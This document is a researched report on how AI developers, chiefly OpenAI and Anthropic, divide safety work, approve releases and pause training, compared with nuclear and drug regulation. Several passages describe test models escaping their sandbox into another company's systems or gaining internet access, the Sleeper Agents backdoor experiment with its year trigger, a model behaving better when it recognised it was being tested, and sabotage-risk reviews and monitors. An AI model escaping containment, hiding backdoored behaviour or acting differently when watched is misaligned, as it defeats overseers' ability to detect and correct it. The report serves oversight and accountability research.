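OpenAI set up Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, as Goldman explains in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The amount was fixed, so the team's share would shrink as the fast-growing company added more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that share would fall from 20 per cent in 2023 to 1.25 per cent by 2027.

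Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that their team, Superalignment, had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the share of computing power it had been promised. If so, the promise did not give the team financial independence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April, told Goldman that by August 2024 about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI remained. He thought people were giving up one by one. These numbers are one former employee's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so OpenAI didn't lose all of Superalignment's research when it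 dissolved the team.

AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. OpenAI closed the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Another team, Mission Alignment, mainly helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, but the two teams did different jobs. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

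None of these teams approved releases, so closing them didn't remove anyone's veto. It may have reduced the research and frank advice OpenAI received, which is roughly what Leike complained about.

### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness team was closer to release decisions. OpenAI created it and the Safety Advisory Group in its first safety framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The team's job was to test the limits of what models could do and report the results, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

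The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards should be, so the framework requires it to halt development of any model at that level until it has.

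Suppose a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems. The decision would go through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the Safety Advisory Group a report on what the model can do.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts.
3. Staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how much risk would remain.
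4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group makes a few final decisions, such as whether the framework covers a particular model. But the chief executive or a deputy appoints its chair and its members, and members serve one-year terms. They could decline to reappoint a member who kept recommending delays. Bank boards approve the dismissal of chief risk officers to stop executives from removing them for unwelcome advice.

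The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A group that recommends a delay may therefore have to argue about competitors' actions as well as about the model.

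The group has no formal right to decide, but it has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority if leaders accept nearly all of its recommendations. A published count of accepted and rejected recommendations would show whether they do.

Having a separate head of safety did not obviously protect testing time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from shortly before the 2025 revision that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety manager, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Shorter reviews are not necessarily weaker, because automated tests can be faster without being worse.

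### Two formal requests for delay

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month it dissolved Superalignment. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. He said that its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays many other times, and that the company had not pushed back.

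Kolter's account of the committee delaying models is better evidence that it has real power than a written rule, which might never be used. But Kolter doesn't say which models it delayed, for how long or why. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports the testimony and doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that it has its own staff. If it has no staff to investigate, the committee probably depends heavily on what executives choose to tell it. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and every director on that board except Kolter also sits on the company's board.

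### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This is the usual argument for embedding safety staff, and it is a good one because a safety researcher who sees a model behaving in a worrying way during training can still ask for different training data.

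Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less power to delay or block a product. The merger also gives one executive two missions, which makes it harder to hold that person accountable for either. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, so the change may have been smaller than it sounds.

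Several other safety leaders left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Achiam; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. But the company's revenue chief and a former chief operating officer were also leaving as OpenAI prepared to go public, so the departures alone are weak evidence of a dispute about safety.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and explained his departure by calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Leike had told the Financial Times in August that the company was still neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight as evidence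 about 2026, because Leike had left two years earlier and joined Anthropic, a competitor. But Robinson's account is one person's view of a large company, and a culture can be broken for reasons unrelated to who reports to whom.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. On 18 August, a spokesperson denied this to The Next Web, saying that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial.

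In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether specialists with different subjects and a shared boss are still a team.

It is unclear whether anyone still considers the different risks together. If a model fell just short of the High level for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, both specialists could correctly report that it had not crossed a threshold. Somebody would still need to ask whether a model that can nearly break into a laboratory's computers and nearly guide a novice through making a pathogen is more dangerous than either specialist had judged. On OpenAI's account, that job presumably falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

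It also matters who appraises the specialists. According to The Next Web's original article, they were inside the teams that ship products, where their managers would have an interest in launching. If they report to Jain, as OpenAI says, their manager is at least responsible for safety, although Jain's manager is now responsible for research too.

OpenAI called the change streamlining. A stronger argument, from The Next Web, is that warnings can accumulate in a central team without anyone acting on them, whereas specialists who work alongside the engineers can get problems fixed. This argument and the worry about combined risks are both reasonable, and a company could address both by embedding the specialists and giving one person the sole job of comparing their findings.

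### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or restricted its own work several times in the months around the merger:

- **By 20 July**, it had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this pause, which probably began before the merger.
- **In July**, models under test got out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored them case by case.
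- **On 7 August**, it said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- **On 18 August**, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.
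- **From 20 September to 1 October**, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. But the pauses were short, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

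Fortune also reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level. So a rule written in 2025 still had an effect after OpenAI reassigned the staff most closely associated with it.

However, OpenAI interpreted its framework leniently. The framework required the company to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards it should have specified beforehand. OpenAI could answer that it specified them on 7 August and paused any work that did not meet them.

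The chief executive has the final say in such disputes unless the board steps in. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise to halt is also missing from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new laws.

The July incident does not support the old structure either. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Heidecke was still head of safety systems at the time, but having a separate leader for safety did not ensure that anyone stopped the test.

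### Stopping by default

After July, OpenAI changed its rules for stopping work. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule requires the people who want to continue to show that it is safe, whereas the engineers who worried about the shuttle Columbia had to prove that it was in danger.

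The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. That happens to match the share promised to Superalignment, but this computing power is harder to withhold. A separate research team gets computing power only if someone allocates it, whereas monitoring that is a required part of a training run gets it automatically.

The new system only partly worked in September. It detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

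OpenAI has since built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop works through the computing system that all the models share, so researchers don't each have to remember to write an off switch. If the control system fails, the models' output stops too. This is a secure default, like the shared database tool in software security, and a good example of a mitigation that a central team can build once for everybody. Someone still has to give the order, which was the slow step in September.

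### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin. Not For Private Gain found in September that the company had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices.

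That post argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. Ideally, these would be safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a training run, the claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet. The researchers would have to describe each barrier, report what happened when they tried to break through it, and explain what would stop the model if it failed. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each advance in AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

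The quality of a safety case depends on how well someone has tried to find holes in it. Researchers who want to continue a training run will look for evidence that it is safe. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates model implies that someone else should be rewarded for finding tests that nobody has run. If that person and the researchers both report to the executive who needs the run to succeed, the reviewer may be too lenient.

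In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test it in isolation. In internal deployment, they use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's code and internal messages. In external deployment, customers use it. A model can enter the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

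Reviewing models before internal deployment gives safety staff a say well before launch, as Chen wanted. It also means treating internal use as dangerous in itself, which makes sense because the worst failures that summer involved models no customer had used.

In November, authority was divided much as it was in the 2025 framework. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Because the group isn't required to examine every decision, it can miss an important one. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the group has the final say if staff disagree.

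### Did OpenAI become less willing to stop?

The August and September pauses came after OpenAI had put safety under research, so they are evidence that a company that merges the two will still stop for safety reasons. They are much weaker evidence that such a company will stop early enough and for long enough.

Most companies would probably pause after an incident as public as July's, whatever their structure. Suppose a company would have a 95 per cent chance of pausing if its restraint had survived a merger, and a 70 per cent chance if its restraint had badly weakened, if only to reassure regulators. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should be only about 58 per cent confident after a pause that restraint had survived. A pause without such an incident would be stronger evidence. If the chances of that were 30 and 5 per cent, someone with the same starting point should become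 about 86 per cent confident.

The decision on Astra falls between these cases. OpenAI's own tests prompted it, and Astra was not involved in the July incident. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. But in its announcement on 18 August, it named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent, and by then politicians and regulators were watching closely.

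By mid-August, OpenAI had not said who asked for that month's pause. If safety staff won the argument for it because they already worked alongside the researchers, the pause supports Chen's case for integration. If the company's lawyers insisted on it, the safety teams' reporting line may have made no difference. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if it had kept safety separate. It might have paused in June, when staff linked the suspicious activity to a test, or researchers might have ignored a safety team they rarely spoke to.

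Pauses are also evidence only of a company's willingness to stop. Leike's complaint in 2024 was partly about research, and a company could halt promptly after every incident but still spend too little on learning how to control its models. In November, OpenAI said it could not yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team to work on a harder version of the same problem.

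## How do other AI companies divide safety work?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also have to decide who can stop a model, and each has published a safety framework. (xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026.) The table shows who does what, according to these frameworks and the companies' descriptions of their own teams. The versions of the frameworks used here date from 2025, except Anthropic's. "Not disclosed" means the framework doesn't name anyone. The last row covers only published procedures, since any board could presumably overrule its executives.

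| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Central alignment and interpretability teams | Central research teams | Research division and AI red team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Standards | Board approves the policy | Company framework, which a council reviews | Office of Responsible AI | Company framework; authors not disclosed | Company framework; authors not disclosed |
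| Safeguards | Safeguards team, with security and training staff | Model teams and Google's trust and safety group | Product teams | Research and product teams | A planned "risk owner" for each danger |
| Release approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Review councils | Executive officers or their delegates | A leadership team; members not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Overruling a decision | Board told beforehand; no stated veto | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

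### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before releasing it, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes its governance commitments as similar.

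In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan presumably understands the models much better than a risk officer hired from a bank would. But he is judging his own company's science, so the post has little of the managerial independence that the National Research Council's committee described. Staff who think the company has broken its policy can use a separate reporting procedure. Anthropic publishes that procedure and a policy against retaliation.

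Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now promises less than it did. In the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. One of the industry recommendations is for controls that would prevent even a chief executive from bypassing the rules on using the most capable models internally. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

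If a company has promised in writing to stop, members of its safety group can cite that promise instead of relying on persuasion alone. Anthropic's leaders can still choose to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is fairly strong evidence of restraint, but not evidence that anybody below him could have forced it.

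Under the two people who sign, Anthropic divides the work by subject. Its alignment researchers study whether models behave as their developers intend. Its Safeguards team works against misuse, for example with classifiers, which are filters that detect requests about biological weapons. The company also pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, and it set itself the goal of building an automated attacker that would match or beat all those outsiders combined. By its own assessment, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal three months ahead of schedule.

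*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's latest assessment, notes Anthropic's disclosure that one of its classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A specialist team with its own name and budget can evidently miss a gap in its own work for a long time, which is an argument for having someone outside the team check it.

### A team that attacks its colleagues' claims

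Anthropic has had such a team, called Alignment Stress-Testing, since January 2024. Evan Hubinger, who announced it, said it would look for ways the company's alignment methods and tests could fail, and demonstrate those failures by experiment.

In its first project, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. In the larger models, the bad behaviour persisted after the usual safety training. Training on examples that set off the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the hidden behaviour. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such models, but it does show that the safety training a company relies on might not remove hidden faults.

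Anthropic's stress-testing team is close to what Dewatripont and Tirole recommend in their advocates model. An alignment researcher who has spent a year on a method would rather not discover that it fails, but for a stress-tester that discovery is a success. The team is still part of Anthropic, so it provides only an internal check.

In October 2025 Anthropic tried adding an outside check. Four staff wrote the main report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler reviewed it internally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote a second review, and Anthropic published both. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the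 risk was low and listed its disagreements with the reasoning.

### METR agrees, for a different reason

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the argument as a chain of claims, which come down to three reasons for calm:

- The models probably can't do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- They probably don't have hidden harmful aims, judging by earlier models, the way these ones were trained and tests of their behaviour.
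- If they did, monitoring and other barriers would probably stop them before a catastrophe.

Claude also reviewed the assessment, but it is Anthropic's own model and therefore far from independent.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly for the first reason. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, partly because of some examples that the company left out of the public version.

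If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, each more capable model weakens that reassurance. A reviewer who could only approve or refuse would have approved them, and nobody would have learned that the approval was temporary.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge only what the company had chosen to write down. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

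METR had far more access for its next review, which examined whether AI is speeding up AI research. In February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low. The reviewers also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

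Greater access brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take many of the reasons for them on trust.

In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access as its own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement would not be a real check, because METR has too few people and too many friends at the company, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

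METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. The blunt language of the October review is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The review doesn't resolve the concern about authority, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release.

### Interpretability researchers turn to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside a model as it works, and for years it hoped to explain a neural network completely. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would now concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, but the team was making good progress on translating a model's internal activity into readable text. Such tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in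 production, though Lindsey said they were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had made a similar shift a year earlier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, cited one of Anthropic's studies as an influence. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found the internal activity associated with this recognition, suppressed it, and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers learned that the first results had been too favourable without needing a full explanation of the network.

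A central research group with no say over releases risks producing work that nobody uses. Anthropic's interpretability team is more likely than most to have its work used, because the company's policy now calls for alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate interpretability, so someone has to ask for the team's results before each Risk Report. These requests may displace research that would take longer than 18 months. If readable text turns out to be an unreliable guide to what a model is doing, the company may wish more people had kept trying to explain the network.

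### Councils at Google, executives at Microsoft

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gives decisions to committees. When a model reaches an early warning level for a dangerous capability, staff draw up a response plan, which a governance body must approve. Its examples of such bodies are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust and Compliance Council for the whole of Google. If the model then crosses the danger threshold, a governance body must also judge the model's safety case adequate before general release.

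The framework doesn't specify which council handles which case, or what happens if two of them disagree. A manager with a weak plan would presumably prefer to send it to the council most likely to approve it. The councils also include senior executives. The chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, so that council had close ties to the business.

Google separates testing from building more carefully. According to its technical reports on the Gemini models, the developers run their own safety tests during training, and staff outside the development team run a second set for the people who decide on release. These testers keep their questions secret and tell the developers only their general findings. This prevents a team from training its model to pass the test. It also makes problems harder to fix, because a developer who hears that the model is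 weak on medical advice doesn't learn which answers were wrong.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets standards and reviews sensitive uses through its network of champions, and a central red team attacks products before release. That team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by early 2025. For the most capable models, the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also requires staff to assess whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or act dangerously on its own. Staff then write a recommendation, in which they must argue, among other things, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the decision. The framework leaves open who a delegate may be, although someone from the division selling the model would face very different pressures from someone in the central office.

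Microsoft has bypassed a review body at least once. It needed approval from a Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI before releasing major new models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board reviewed it. A Microsoft spokesperson first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had. The test was small, but nobody outside the two companies knew about the lapse for more than a year.

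### What Meta and xAI don't disclose

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes a sensible sequence. Research and product teams assess the risk that remains after mitigation, reviewers from other departments join in as needed, and a leadership team approves the model, asks for more tests or requires stronger safeguards. The framework doesn't identify the leaders. If they are the executives responsible for launching the model, the product team is in effect approving its own work.

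Meta has moved risk review for its apps closer to product teams. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and social risk. A team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. This approach works only if the questionnaire can be used to identify those decisions correctly.

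Outsiders have had some view of how Google and Meta use AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside both companies, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. It did not cover Microsoft or xAI.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is unusually precise about pass marks. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Both marks are lenient. If a model answers 5 per cent of restricted queries and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords the request 14 times has about an even chance of getting an answer. Other safeguards might still stop them.

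The framework also proposed a risk owner for each major danger, which would at least make responsibility clear. It did not specify who would check the owners' work or approve releases. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report until August. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the company's safety team had only two or three people for much of 2025. With so few people, it would make little difference whether the team was central or embedded.

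### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues offer the most systematic comparison. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They support each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so readers can check them. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

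Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture. They suggest that one reason for the gap is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods of analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need inventing. The median score on governance was only 20 per cent, so this is where most companies could gain most by copying one another, although no single company has adopted all the best practices. On having an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar. The median company scored zero.

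These scores grade companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and they measure whether a commitment is present more than whether it is any good. A company could raise its score by describing a risk officer whom everyone ignores, or lose marks for failing to mention excellent reviewers. Culture is especially hard to grade this way, because a company can promise an anonymous reporting line in its framework, but the document can't show whether employees feel safe using it. The scores also go out of date quickly. They were published in December 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy less than three months later.

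### Should safety staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that researchers who prioritize safety should leave these companies. In his open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he contends that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, moving a safety team to a different reporting line changes very little, since every line ends with an executive who believes the company must stay ahead.

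Bengio concedes that there are reasons to stay, above all that insiders have much more information and far greater resources than the public. He also has an interest in people leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI by other methods, and in the letter he asks readers to come and help organisations like it.

The case for staying relies on a different account of how companies influence each other. Amodei gave it later in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. He was not answering Bengio, but his "race to the top" theory is the opposite of Bengio's. It holds that a company at the frontier can show that careful development is possible and so raise the standard for everyone. As evidence, he listed costly decisions such as strict biological safeguards and support for a Californian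 safety law. Calvin's list included Anthropic's retreat from its unilateral commitments to stop. Amodei defended that change as necessary flexibility, but a company would also say this if competition had lowered its standards. Like Bengio, he has an interest in the answer, because Anthropic had filed to go public by late October.

The effect of resignations depends on who leaves as well as how many. Suppose a company has ten safety reviewers, four of whom would object to a certain dangerous release, and it assigns two at random to review it. The chance that at least one objects is 67 per cent. If three of the four resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, the chance falls to 20 per cent. That is a serious loss if objections usually stop a release. But if executives overrule 19 objections out of 20, the resignations only cut the chance of stopping the release from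 about 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and the three reviewers might well do more good elsewhere. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often an objection changes a decision, and none of these companies publishes that figure.

Some staff leave to check the companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR by arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He has knowledge of Anthropic that few outside reviewers have, and friendships of the kind that worry Gyges.

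## What separation do laws and voluntary agreements require, and who checks it?

A company that sets up a safety group can usually merge or close it whenever it likes, as OpenAI has done several times. But in some older industries, the law requires someone other than the product's makers to carry out certain checks. Technology companies now face similar rules, though most are looser. The table compares what six laws and agreements require of a checking group inside the company.

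| Law or agreement | Main jobs of the checking group | Can it block a product? | Separation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear quality assurance rule (1970) | Checking that people did safety work properly | Not expressly | Enough independence from cost and schedule |
| US drug manufacturing rule (1978) | Approving procedures, ingredients and finished drugs | Yes | A unit with its own authority, but no set reporting line |
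| EU data protection officer (2018) | Advice and monitoring | No | No instructions, no dismissal for doing the job, direct line to top management |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Monitoring, and seeing that the company reduces risks | No | Independence from operations, direct line to top management |
| EU AI code of practice (2025) | Supporting and monitoring risk management | No | An executive who doesn't also run research or products, or another suitable arrangement |
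| White House accord (2026) | Checking that internal controls work | Not expressly | None |

### Nuclear plants and medicines

The nuclear rule, Appendix B, applies to companies that build and run nuclear power plants in the United States. Its clause on organisation, which NRC (2009) quotes in a presentation, distinguishes doing work well from checking that it was done well. For example, a welder joins two pipes and an inspector examines the weld. Inspectors and their managers must have enough authority to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

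That wording protects inspectors from only two pressures, and only when those pressures conflict with safety. It doesn't prescribe an organisation chart, and another part of Appendix B bars designers from checking their own designs but lets their colleagues do it. So the rule separates testing from building but largely leaves mitigation to the builders.

The drug rule is much more direct. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every manufacturer to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's quality, and it must have access to adequate laboratories.

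Suppose a batch of tablets contains too little of the active ingredient because the mixer ran for too short a time. The quality unit rejects the batch. The production staff work out a longer mixing time and use it if the unit approves the new procedure. The unit therefore controls standards and release approval but doesn't fix the problem itself.

The drug rule doesn't specify who appraises the head of the unit or sets their bonus, so a manufacturer could give the veto to someone who is afraid to use it. But the unit has its own access to evidence, which the safety staff on the space shuttle lacked. Regulators evidently still like the design, because eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality unit* gives the same power to a unit at companies that make medical gases. The design would be harder to copy for AI models, because people still disagree about how to test them.

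### Did the older rules work?

One objection to all such rules is that a company can comply just by filling a post and keeping records. The Dodd-Frank Act's requirements that banks have risk committees and chief risk officers may have failed for this reason.

By the early 1980s, several American nuclear plants under construction also had serious defects, although Appendix B applied to all of them. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, the NRC found false quality records and harassment of quality inspectors. It imposed a fine in 1981 and halted safety-related construction in 1982. In 1984 the owners decided to convert the nearly finished plant to coal.

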